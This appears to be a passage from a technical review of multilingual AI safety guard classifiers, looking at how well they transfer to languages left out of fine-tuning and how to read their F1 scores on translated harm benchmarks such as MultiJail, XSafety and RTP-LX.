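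The amount of pretraining text in the fine-tuning language also seems to matter. Bansal and Mishra fine-tuned separate guards on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi, which they class as high-, medium- and low-resource languages, and tested them in 15 languages of the Indian group. Average F1 was 85.6 for the guard trained on Hindi, 84.8 for Kannada and 78.0 for Sindhi. A backbone pretrained on little Sindhi text probably represents Sindhi examples less accurately, so the guard learns less from them. But Bansal and Mishra machine-translated the fine-tuning data, and the Sindhi translations may be worse. Script could also contribute, because Sindhi is usually written in a form of the Arabic script and most languages in the group are not.

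A familiar script is a weaker predictor of how well a model will handle a new language. The smaller version of CREST was fine-tuned without Galician, Icelandic, Hausa or Marathi data. It averaged 82.9 in Galician but only 78.5 in Icelandic and 79.1 in Hausa, although all three use the Latin alphabet. Bansal and Mishra attribute the Icelandic result to the language's many word forms, which the tokenizer breaks into fragments. Marathi, which shares a script with Hindi, scored 83.4.

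Verma and colleagues compared OmniGuard's accuracy in each language with the underlying Llama model's accuracy at judging whether translated film reviews were positive or negative. The two were generally correlated, but in some cases OmniGuard was fairly accurate even where Llama did little better than guessing. This could mean that detecting harm requires less understanding than judging a review, perhaps because a few words are enough. It could also mean that the classifier tends to flag text it can't interpret, which would look like success on test sets made up mostly of harmful prompts.

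### Translating into English first

A developer can avoid relying on a multilingual representation by translating each message into English and judging the translation with an English classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built such a system for 132 languages. One component identifies the language, a second translates the message, and a third, with three billion parameters, judges the English text.

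Their translator, mBART-50, originally handled about 50 languages. The researchers extended it to 132 by fine-tuning it on Google translations of safety data, because they suspected its earlier training had contained little harmful text. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a reference version. After fine-tuning, the average score was 39.7 in the original languages and 19.1 in the added ones.

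To test the whole system, they translated 500 English responses into the other languages and ran them through X-Guard.

| Test language | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 96% | 1% |
| All other languages | 70.4% | 65% | 23% |

Both error rates rose sharply, as happens when a guard gets worse at telling safe text from unsafe. The same classifier was used throughout and always received English text, so most of the damage must have happened in translation. The figures match what we would expect if translation had destroyed the meaning of 56% of the texts and the classifier had flagged 40% of those at random. Real translations lose meaning by degrees, so this is only a rough estimate of how much information was lost. Some of it may have been lost when the researchers translated the test out of English, before X-Guard translated it back.

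X-Guard was more accurate in Hindi (85.0%) and Thai (81.0%) than in French (70.4%) and Spanish (70.8%), although French and Spanish usually rank higher by resources. Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies messages without translating them, scored 72.8% in Hindi, 75.0% in Thai, 87.2% in French and 80.6% in Spanish. All four were among the original languages of X-Guard's translator, so a buyer could not have predicted the weak French and Spanish results from the language list. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

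*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta and two universities, made a broader comparison using toxicity datasets in 17 languages, with text by real users and labels by human annotators. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had not been trained on data from the same source as the test. When it had, translation did better in only three of seven languages. A developer with good labelled data in a language will therefore often do better without translation, but for most languages such data doesn't exist.

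The researchers compared the systems by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the worked example, AUC is 0.998 in English and stays there when the scores shift in either direction, but falls to 0.76 when the average toxic and benign scores move closer together. AUC shows which route better separates toxic from benign texts, but a developer still needs labelled data to find a threshold that works.

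With one fixed English classifier and one fixed multilingual classifier, translating helped more when the language had more web text and the translation was better. Translation therefore doesn't necessarily help most where a direct classifier is weakest. When Llama 3.1 judged the texts instead, translating them first improved accuracy in six of the seven lower-resource languages. Whether translation helps a language with little text seems to depend on whether the translator or the classifier handles it worse. The study didn't test recent guard models like Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard as direct classifiers, so it doesn't settle whether translation or direct classification works better for current guards.

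Harmful text also causes problems that ordinary translation tests don't measure. Some chat models refuse to translate toxic messages, so the classifier judges the refusal instead of the message. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 for translation reduced these refusals in all 17 languages but improved detection in only 11, mostly those with more resources. An accurate translation can also lose the harmful meaning, as when *inyenzi* becomes "cockroach". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* adds that translation can introduce toxic content as well as hide it, and that dialects and mixed-language messages are especially prone to errors.

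A guard that translates messages before judging them inherits its language coverage from the translator. The translator's supported languages may include some for which nobody has checked whether translation preserves threats and slurs. Any test of such a guard in Twi has to run the messages through every step, including language identification.

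## Experiments that leave languages out of fine-tuning

The direct way to test premise 2 is to fine-tune a classifier in some languages and score it in others. Hate speech researchers did this before guard models existed, and their results were mostly discouraging.

### Hate speech detection before 2022

Labelled hate speech was scarce outside English, so a classifier trained on one language that worked in another would have saved a lot of annotation. *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings* (2021) describes an attempt at this transfer in English, Spanish and Italian. Word representations built for hate speech generally transferred better than general-purpose ones.

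Another 2021 study of the same three languages, by Nozza, found that transfer depended heavily on the target of the hate. Nozza took mBERT, a model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, fine-tuned it on social media posts in one language, and tested it in all three. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (Montariol, Riabi and Seddah, 2022) reprints the scores in macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and for harmless ones. If half the posts are hateful, a classifier that labels every post hateful scores 33.3.

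For hate against immigrants, the classifier trained on Italian scored 66.6 in Spanish, slightly better than the one trained on Spanish (63.0). For hate against women, the classifier trained on Spanish scored only 33.7 in Italian, compared with 80.8 for the one trained on Italian. Nozza attributed the poor transfer to swearing. The Spanish word *puta* is slang for a prostitute, but people often use it just for emphasis. A classifier that has learned from another language to treat such words as misogyny will wrongly flag ordinary Spanish swearing.

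Montariol and colleagues repeated the experiment with three backbones and equal amounts of data in each language. The table gives averages of their scores for hate against women.

| Backbone | Trained and tested in the same language | Trained in one, tested in another |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 80.1 | 46.7 |
| XLM-R | 81.1 | 54.9 |
| XLM-T | 83.1 | 61.4 |

XLM-T is XLM-R further pretrained on 200 million tweets without hate labels. Better backbones barely changed scores within a language but raised scores across languages by almost 15 points. So premise 1 matters for premise 2, because pretraining on more informal text helps the judgement transfer across languages. Even XLM-T lost about 22 points when the language changed. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) called zero-shot performance "lacking" and instead examined how much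 labelled data a new language needs.

Newer backbones have improved transfer between only some pairs of languages. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version in all 14. The Urdu version scored 85 in Hindi, the same as the Hindi version. The English version scored 78 in French, compared with 94 for the French version, and the Chinese version scored 38 in Arabic, compared with 91 for the Arabic version. Of the factors they measured, similarity between languages best predicted transfer.

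Adding languages could also lower scores. When Bokaei and colleagues pooled all 14 datasets, the score fell from 80 to 64 in Persian and from 78 to 62 in Malay. Pooling only languages that had transferred well to each other raised the scores to 83 and 80. But different teams had collected the datasets from different platforms, using their own definitions of hate, so some of the failures may come from disagreement about labels rather than from language.

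The guard experiments mostly avoid that problem by translating one English dataset, so every language has the same items with the same labels. This isolates the effect of language better but leaves out most of the local swearing that caused problems in Nozza's study.

### CultureGuard: from two training languages to twelve

Joshi, Paul and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most informative of these experiments in *CultureGuard* (2025). They started from English prompts and responses with safety labels. One language model picked out the items tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for the target culture, still in English. Google Translate then translated everything into eight other languages. The team translated each item back into English and dropped it if an existing guard now gave it a different safety label. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting 386,661 examples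 in nine languages.

To study transfer, they trained versions on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each one in the same 17.

| Training languages | Added at this step | Unseen, out of 17 | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 15 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 13 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 11 | 84.8 | 83.9 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 8 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
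| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 5 | 85.3 | 84.7 |

Each F1 is an average over all 17 languages, trained and unseen, so a higher figure doesn't by itself prove transfer. But when Arabic and Japanese were added to the first two training languages, the average on prompts rose by 5.2 points, or 88 points in total over the 17 languages. If only Arabic and Japanese had improved, each would have had to gain 44 points, starting from about 41. That is very unlikely, because a guard that NVIDIA had trained on English alone already scored 57 in Arabic and 50 in Japanese. Some of the gain therefore almost certainly went to languages that were still unseen.

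For the version trained on nine languages, the unseen average can be worked out. Joshi and colleagues publish scores for the nine trained languages in an appendix. These average between 85.15 and 85.58, depending on which variant of the culturally adapted guard they used for this experiment. The average for the other eight is then

(17 × 84.95 − 9 × 85.15) / 8 = 84.7

or 84.2 with the higher figure. The unseen languages were therefore only 0.4 to 1.3 points behind the trained ones. The same calculation on Kumar and colleagues' test set, which NVIDIA did not write, also puts the two groups about level.

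Direct training added little in the later steps. The total rose by about 18 points as the number of training languages increased from four to twelve. If nothing else changed, the eight languages that moved from unseen to trained gained an average of about 2 points each from having their own training data.

The average across the eight unseen languages is unlikely to hide a failure in one of them. If Hebrew had scored 70, the other seven would have needed to average about 86.5, which is the guard's score in English.

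The eight unseen languages were Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Hebrew, Italian, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. All of them have plenty of text on the web, so the result may not extend to languages with less. Joshi and colleagues write that the guard effectively supports "over 20 languages", but they tested exactly 20 across both test sets and give no separate scores for the 11 it hadn't been trained on. Each added language also brought another translation of the whole dataset, so either the extra language variety or the extra data could have contributed to the jump from two languages to four.

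Safety training for chat models has produced a similar result. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports training a model to refuse harmful requests in 44 languages and attacking it in 60. After training, the attack success rate in the 16 languages left out was at most 1.2 points higher than in the other 44.

### What happened with English alone

The English-only guard, Llama-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, has the same backbone as CultureGuard. Joshi and colleagues also tested that backbone without safety fine-tuning by prompting it to classify each message.

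| Model | Prompts, English | Prompts, eight other languages | Prompts, all nine | Responses, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untuned | not published | at least 74.8 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuned in English | 86.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Fine-tuned in nine languages | 86.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.5 |

Only the overall average is available for the untuned model. Even if it had scored a perfect 100 in English, it would have averaged 74.8 in the other eight languages. The guard fine-tuned in English was therefore at least 13 points worse in those languages than the model NVIDIA started from. On responses, the two models scored about the same.

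This is a serious problem for inferring a guard's language coverage from its backbone's. The backbone could evidently judge Arabic and Japanese prompts to some extent, but the guard built on it was much worse at judging them. A buyer who tested only the backbone would have overestimated the guard in those languages.

The response scores count against the simplest explanation, that the model forgot its other languages during fine-tuning. In Thai, the English-trained guard scored 58.4 on prompts but 78.2 on responses, and a model that had lost its Thai could hardly have scored so high on responses. Responses may be easier to classify, since a refusal is easy to recognise and the guard's input also includes the prompt. Even so, the model forgot at most something narrow, such as how to apply its prompt classification to other languages.

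The English-trained guard was far too lenient outside English. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, its recall was 92% in English but 55% in Chinese, 46% in Thai and 43% in Arabic. The nine-language guard caught 93% of the prompts in Chinese, 91% in Thai and 89% in Arabic. Without false-positive rates, we can't tell whether the English-trained guard gave lower scores to all prompts in these languages or became worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

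Some of the untuned model's lead could come from flagging messages more readily rather than from judging them better. On a test split evenly between harmful and harmless messages, flagging every message gives an F1 of 67, which is higher than the 61.1 that the English-trained guard scored outside English.

The test uses the same taxonomy, or list of what counts as unsafe, as the English guard's training data, so a taxonomy mismatch can't explain the drop. Any mismatch should have hurt the untuned model instead. In English, the guard scored almost the same as the nine-language version.

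*HaloGuard 1.0* offers an explanation that fits these results better. A guard can do well in English and badly in other languages because "its decision boundary was never exercised" in them. English examples alone can't correct where that boundary, the line between safe and unsafe, falls in other languages. Training on one more language may help a great deal. The version of CultureGuard trained on English and Hindi averaged 79.1 over 17 languages, and the English-only guard averaged 63.9 over nine. The languages and training recipes differ, so the 15-point gap is only a rough guide.

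### CREST: choosing languages by cluster

If several training languages are needed, a developer has to decide which ones. Bansal and Mishra let the backbone's own representations guide the choice for CREST:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 of XLM-R's languages, using several translation systems.
2. They ran each sentence through XLM-R and averaged the vectors of its tokens, which gave one vector eᵢ per sentence.
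3. They averaged the N sentences of each language into a single point, μ = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ.
4. They grouped the 100 points with k-means, a method that places a chosen number of centres so that the points lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. They used eight centres.
5. They picked one or two languages with relatively many resources from each group, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 English training examples into the 12 that weren't English.
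6. They fine-tuned all of XLM-R's weights on the combined data.

They justify using eight clusters by "maximal inertia". Inertia is the total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters, and it is largest when there is only one cluster, so the real criterion must have been something else. Spanish, Italian and Romanian are together, as expected, but so are Russian, Finnish and Uyghur. Malay is grouped with Chinese and Thai, while Indonesian is grouped with Filipino and Esperanto, although speakers of Malay and Indonesian can largely understand each other. The clusters are therefore not a reliable guide to which languages are related.

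Bansal and Mishra trained CREST in 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They then tested it in 11 languages that had no training data: Afrikaans, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Javanese, Marathi, Pashto, Sinhala, Slovenian and Thai. The table gives F1 for the larger version, which has 560 million parameters.

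| Test sets | English | Average of 11 unseen languages | Lowest unseen language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 | 82.6 (Icelandic) |
| Four with only harmful prompts | 88.7 | 88.4 | 85.9 (Icelandic) |
| Aegis 2.0, harmful and benign | 85.2 | 81.3 | 78.0 (Icelandic) |
| JBB-Behaviors, harmful and benign | 78.1 | 73.7 | 68.6 (Thai) |

The loss is 1.6 points over all six sets, but about 4 points on the two that include benign prompts. False alarms can't lower the score on the other four, which contain only harmful prompts. Half the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are benign, so flagging every prompt would score 66.7. CREST scores only slightly higher in Thai, at 68.6.

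Javanese shows the same effect in the smaller version of CREST, which scored 85.7 in Javanese and 83.7 in English despite never having trained on Javanese. Most of that lead comes from HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts. CREST scored 91.5 there in Javanese and 80.9 in English. On Aegis, it scored 80.2 in Javanese and 84.2 in English. The guard is probably just more likely to flag Javanese text, rather than better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in Javanese.

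Bansal and Mishra also compared transfer with direct training. They fine-tuned one guard on Hindi, one on Assamese and one on Sindhi.

| Test language | Guard trained on that language | Guard trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Sindhi | 85.6 | 86.1 |

Training on the tested language gave no clear advantage, at least on machine-translated tests. The Sindhi guard's score of 85.6 in Sindhi suggests that poor translations were not the only reason for its weak average across the Indian group. It had learned something from those translations that worked on similarly translated Sindhi but carried over badly to other languages.

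The comparison between the Hindi and Chinese guards also changes when benign prompts count. The Hindi guard had the larger lead in its own group, and Bansal and Mishra conclude that Hindi gives richer and more transferable representations. However, the largest single difference in the Indian group was on HarmBench (89.0 against 80.8). On Aegis and JBB-Behaviors, each guard led in its own group by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the asymmetry nearly disappears. Related languages seem to help each other, but only by about a point, which is too little to support a coverage claim.

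### DuoGuard in Italian and Portuguese

Bansal and Mishra's comparison with other guards contains the clearest case of failed transfer. They translated the six test sets into five European languages. DuoGuard's fine-tuning data included French, German and Spanish, but its claimed support for Italian and Portuguese is based on its backbone model's coverage of those languages.

| Guard | French | German | Spanish | Italian | Portuguese |
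|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 73.8 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 61.4 | 67.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| PolyGuard, smallest version | 86.6 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| CREST, larger version | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.3 |

DuoGuard averaged 74.9 in its three trained languages (French, German and Spanish) and 64.4 in the two inherited ones. Its English average was 73.2, so only the inherited languages lagged behind English.

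The other guards work as controls. Llama Guard 3, which officially supports all five languages, scores nearly the same in each, so the Italian and Portuguese test translations can't be much harder than the others. The smallest PolyGuard has about half a billion parameters, like DuoGuard, and also comes from a Qwen model, but its developers fine-tuned it in Italian and Portuguese, where it scored 86.0 and 85.3. A small Qwen backbone can therefore judge translated harm in Italian, which means DuoGuard's problem lies in premise 2 rather than premise 1.

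This is surprising because conditions for transfer should have been good. Italian and Portuguese are closely related to Spanish and French, use the same alphabet, and have large amounts of text online. CREST, which is about the same size, showed no drop in performance in French, Italian or Portuguese, even though none of the three was in its fine-tuning data.

The mix of training data may be the reason. DuoGuard's examples were mostly in English, and the other three languages combined made up less than a fifth. CREST's developers translated the same dataset into all of its languages, so no single language dominated. But the two guards also differ in backbone, training method and source data, and nobody has tested this explanation by training DuoGuard on a more balanced mix.

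Four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so DuoGuard's low scores in Italian mostly reflect harmful prompts that it missed. A lower threshold might catch some of them, but it would also cause more false alarms, and we can't tell how many from the published figures. DuoGuard's inherited count of 29 languages appears in its own model card and also in Bansal and Mishra's overview of the guards in the same paper.

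### IndicGuard: languages with little text

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to languages with much less available text than Italian or Czech. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in English and ten Indian languages, using about 25,000 examples per language from NVIDIA's CultureGuard dataset, translated with Google Translate. They tested the guard in six languages left out of fine-tuning. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

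| Unseen language | Generic prompts | Culture-bound prompts | Jailbreak prompts | All prompts | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 81.5 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Assamese | 81.1 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 84.1 |
| Maithili | 77.6 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Sanskrit | 77.9 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Dogri | 75.5 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 80.5 |
| Konkani | 73.0 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

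The guard averaged 87.9 on prompts in the ten Indian languages with training data and 79.8 in the six unseen languages, a loss of about 8 points. In Konkani, the loss was nearly 13 points. Bramhecha and colleagues call the loss "marginal" and put it at 4 to 8%, which fits Nepali but not Konkani or Dogri. In another table in their appendix, what seems to be the same model scores 84.5 in the trained Indian languages, which would make the average loss nearer 5 points.

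How closely the languages are related and which script they use don't explain the ranking. Konkani is closely related to Marathi, which was in the training data, and is usually written in the script that Marathi and Hindi share. Nepali uses that script too and did far better. There is much more Nepali than Konkani text online, so the backbone is probably better at Nepali. Machine translation into Konkani is probably also worse than into Nepali, which would lower the Konkani score even for a perfect guard.

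Bramhecha and colleagues also conclude that culture-bound harms are harder to transfer, but their scores support this only weakly. On prompts, the unseen languages averaged 77.8 for both generic and culture-bound items. On responses, they averaged 79.9 for generic items and 74.2 for culture-bound ones, but the trained languages show most of the same drop, from 86.9 to 82.5. Culture-bound responses are evidently harder for this guard in any language, and the drop is only about a point larger in the unseen ones. The culture-bound items also started as rewritten English prompts and reached these languages through Hindi, so they may contain little that is specific to Konkani or Assamese culture.

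The same paper fills a gap in the CultureGuard experiments. Bramhecha and colleagues ran CultureGuard on their own test in nine Indian languages that NVIDIA had not used for training, and published each score. On prompts it averaged 81.3 in these nine, from 78.9 in Malayalam to 82.8 in Marathi. It scored 83.1 in Hindi, which it had trained on, and 86.0 in English. The loss relative to Hindi is only 1.8 points, so CultureGuard's transfer does extend beyond European languages and Korean. (The response scores are less reliable. In every language, CultureGuard's overall score is identical to its score without jailbreaks, which looks like a copying error.)

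IndicGuard scored 6.6 points higher than CultureGuard in those nine languages and 5.6 points higher in Hindi, where both guards had training data. Bramhecha and colleagues attribute the 6.6-point lead to their focus on Indian languages, but the Hindi result suggests that training in the language itself can account for about one point of it. The rest presumably comes from other differences, such as how closely each guard's training data matched the test.

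IndicGuard's evidence on false alarms is very weak. Its developers tested it on XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with truly unsafe ones. They report that it wrongly flagged 0.00% of the benign prompts, caught 58.57% of the unsafe ones, and had an overall accuracy of 58.67%. These percentages fit a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as benign and the guard flagged 263 of the other 449. XSTest contains 250 benign prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the developers used the full set, at least 63 of the 263 flags were false alarms, about a quarter of the benign prompts. The most likely cause of the discrepancy is an error in how they read the labels.

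### AMALIAGuard: adding a language to an existing guard

A developer can also further train a guard that is already claimed to support a language. amalia-llm made *AMALIAGuard-4B*, a version of Qwen3Guard for European Portuguese, by fine-tuning on 15,008 synthetic examples in Portuguese and English. The training data also included selections, mostly machine-translated, from two English safety datasets, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. This training should have produced a large improvement if Qwen3Guard had been poor at Portuguese.

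On the developers' own Portuguese test, F1 rose from 78–91% for the three sizes of Qwen3Guard to 99.65% for AMALIAGuard. This gain is very weak evidence of better Portuguese coverage, because half of AMALIAGuard's twelve categories cover breaches of European data protection law, such as asking for a named person's tax number, which Qwen3Guard wasn't built to detect. The same process also generated the training and test examples, which inflates the score, according to the model card. On a separate, harder test of data protection breaches, recall was only 13% to 31%.

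The results on the two outside datasets conflict. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 63.7% to 76.4%. On WildGuardMix, the best fine-tuned model came within about a point of the original Qwen3Guard, so the extra training brought no gain. The developers had trained on examples from both datasets, so the improvement on ToxicChat may come from learning its criteria for toxicity. To measure what the Portuguese data added, amalia-llm would have to train a second model on the same examples in English only and compare the two in Portuguese.

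### Where transfer held

The scores below come from different tests, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful. All are for prompts.

| Guard | Fine-tuning languages | Unseen languages tested | F1, trained | F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only guard (NVIDIA) | 1 | 8 widely used languages | 86.3 | 61.1 |
| DuoGuard | 4, mostly English | Italian, Portuguese | 74.9 | 64.4 |
| CultureGuard | 9 | 8 with plenty of text | 85.2 to 85.6 | 84.2 to 84.7 |
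| CultureGuard | 9 | 9 Indian languages | 83.1 (Hindi) | 81.3 |
| CREST, larger version | 13 | 11, from Galician to Hausa | 86.3 (English) | 84.8 |
| IndicGuard | 11 | 6 Indian languages | 87.9 | 79.8 |

Transfer to the left-out languages held up when several different languages each made up a substantial share of the fine-tuning data. The two guards that lost 10 points or more were fine-tuned only or mostly on English. Four languages were enough for CultureGuard, which had a full translation of the dataset for each, but not for DuoGuard. The balance between languages may therefore matter more than their number, though no experiment has varied one without the other.

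The backbone also needs to handle the unseen language reasonably well. IndicGuard was trained on eleven languages, several of them related to the unseen ones, but still lost nearly 13 points in Konkani. A guard trained on a broad mix of languages seems likely to lose one or two points in Czech or Marathi. The loss is likely to be larger in languages with as little text as Konkani or Dogri, and a developer can't predict how much larger without testing.

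All the guards in the table were tested on translated prompts. Most of these tests used either the same definition of harm as in training or prompts that are harmful by almost any definition. The hate speech studies used posts that people had written in each language, and transfer often failed even between Spanish and Italian. Bansal and Mishra note that CREST is weaker on untranslated, culturally specific questions. None of these experiments reports a false-positive rate for any individual unseen language, so even the best results give those languages tested coverage at most.

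## Scores on translated harm sets and how to read them

Under premise 3, test scores show that a guard works in a language. For most guards, the published scores outside English come from five public harm sets. The sets differ in who wrote the prompts, how each language's version was made and how many harmless items they include, so an F1 of 90 on one set may be a weaker result than 75 on another.

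### How the five sets were made

Four of the five consist mainly of translations.

| Set | Languages | Items per language | Translation | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | 1,725 | GPT-4o | about 57% of prompts |
| RTP-LX | about 40 | about 1,000 | professional translators | probably few |
| MultiJail | 10 | 315 | native speakers | none intended |
| XSafety | 10 | 2,800 | Google Translate, then proofreaders | some, share unknown |

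Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuardPrompts from the test part of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. Each item is a prompt with a response. GPT-4o translated the text, looked for errors in its translation and revised it. As a check, three people judged each of 50 items per language, drawn from the training and test data. Their majority verdicts on the originals and the translations had an agreement score of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The judges' agreement with one another was only 0.46. A lead of one or two points on this set may therefore only reflect whose idea of harm the labels follow.

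The share of harmless prompts in the table is an estimate based on the precision, recall and accuracy that *SingGuard* reports for Llama Guard 3 on this set. Those three figures are consistent only if about 43% of the prompts are harmful, which leaves about 57% harmless.

RTP-LX is a set of toxic prompts. According to *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), professionals translated some from English, and people wrote others to draw out toxic text specific to a culture. Joshi and colleagues count 38 languages, while the averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cover 40. Each prompt has a toxicity rating, and Kumar and colleagues treat any rating above 1 as unsafe. The version that *SingGuard* used must include at least a few prompts labeled safe, because Llama Guard 3's precision on it was below 100%.

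Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, keeping only the first sentence of each conversation. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, including Italian, Thai, Swahili and Javanese, and a separate group checked a sample of the translations. The set has no harmless prompts because it was built to measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and 28.25% of the Bengali ones.

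XSafety also began as a test for chatbots. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) collected 200 items for each of 14 kinds of risk, taking 13 of these kinds from a Chinese benchmark, and removed sentences tied to Chinese culture. Professional proofreaders corrected the machine translations in two rounds, changing 15.5% of them and then 3.4%. Many of the items, such as "I feel like my life has no meaning" and a request for a list of pornographic sites to block, are risky only because a chatbot might answer them badly. A guard that lets these through hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

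Aya Red-teaming is the only one of the five whose prompts aren't translations. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes how paid native speakers wrote them in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. They also supplied English translations and marked each harm as "global" or "local", where a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. All the prompts are meant to be harmful, so this set can't be used to measure false alarms either.

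Anyone who tests a guard on XSafety or MultiJail first has to decide which prompts count as harmful. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o label the prompts twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of another guard, Aegis. Changing the instructions moved most scores by only a few points, but using a different team's labels can change them far more. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the Qwen version of PolyGuard scored 72 on the English part of XSafety and about 35 on the rest. Joshi and colleagues give the same guard an average of 64.5 over seven of the set's languages. Including English can't explain the difference, since one score of 72 and six of 35 average about 40. The two teams probably labelled the prompts differently.

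### Scores by language on RTP-LX

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on RTP-LX in ten named languages and gives one average for 30 others. The table shows some of these F1 scores, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The last two columns show the gaps between languages.

| Guard | English | Arabic | 30 others | Gap, Arabic | Gap, 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
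| WildGuard, 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 | 76.6 | 56.4 |
| NVIDIA's English-only guard, 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 74.3 | 59.7 |
| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 90.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 91.6 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 3.7 | 8.2 |

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), which introduces a competing guard, reproduces these results incorrectly. It gives the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard the scores of the eight-billion-parameter model. It lists the smaller model at 83.9 in the 30 other languages, but the Qwen Team measured 79.8. It also lists the smaller model's loose-mode score in Arabic as 88.3, but the original figure is 40.5.

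### Comparing each language with English

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both score badly in Arabic, but for different reasons. Llama Guard 3 scores almost as badly in English, so the language can account for only a few points. WildGuard, which was trained on English data, has nearly the highest English score in the table but a far lower score in Arabic. The prompts and the standard for toxicity are broadly the same in both languages, so most of WildGuard's drop must come from the change of language.

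Llama Guard 3's results on other sets suggest that it covers a narrower range of harm than RTP-LX does. It seems to catch requests for dangerous help but miss a good deal of offensive language. On MultiJail, which consists largely of requests for harmful help, Kumar and colleagues measured 79.9 in English and 78.1 in the other languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists English scores of 99.0 on HarmBench and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, but only 53.8 on ToxicChat.

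The list of harm categories can't be the whole explanation, because PolyGuard uses the same list as Llama Guard 3 and scores 91.2 on English RTP-LX. The two guards probably differ in how broadly they apply the categories. When the models that labelled PolyGuard's training data disagreed, Kumar and colleagues had a third model decide, and it tended to find a violation.

WildGuard's decline is uneven, with scores of 80.6 in Chinese, 80.3 in Spanish, 74.8 in French, 53.1 in Japanese, 41.5 in Indonesian and a low of 17.3 in Arabic. Some of what it learned in English clearly carried over, but a buyer who checked only Spanish and Chinese would greatly overestimate its performance in the other languages. Choosing a guard by its English score would be even worse, because the two guards with the highest English scores in the table have by far the largest gaps.

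The smallest version of Qwen3Guard scores 1.9 points below the largest in English, but 12.7 points below it in Arabic and 11.7 in the 30 other languages. A developer who compares the two only in English would underestimate how much worse the smallest model does in other languages.

A gap can also come from the test itself, and comparing several guards can help detect this. In Kumar and colleagues' XSafety results, all eleven guards score lower outside English, nine of them by more than 30 points. PolyGuard is among the nine, although it was fine-tuned on eight of the set's nine non-English languages and loses only 7.5 points on MultiJail. Language is unlikely to explain such large drops in so many guards with different training. The labels, or the share of prompts labelled harmful, may well differ between the English and non-English parts.

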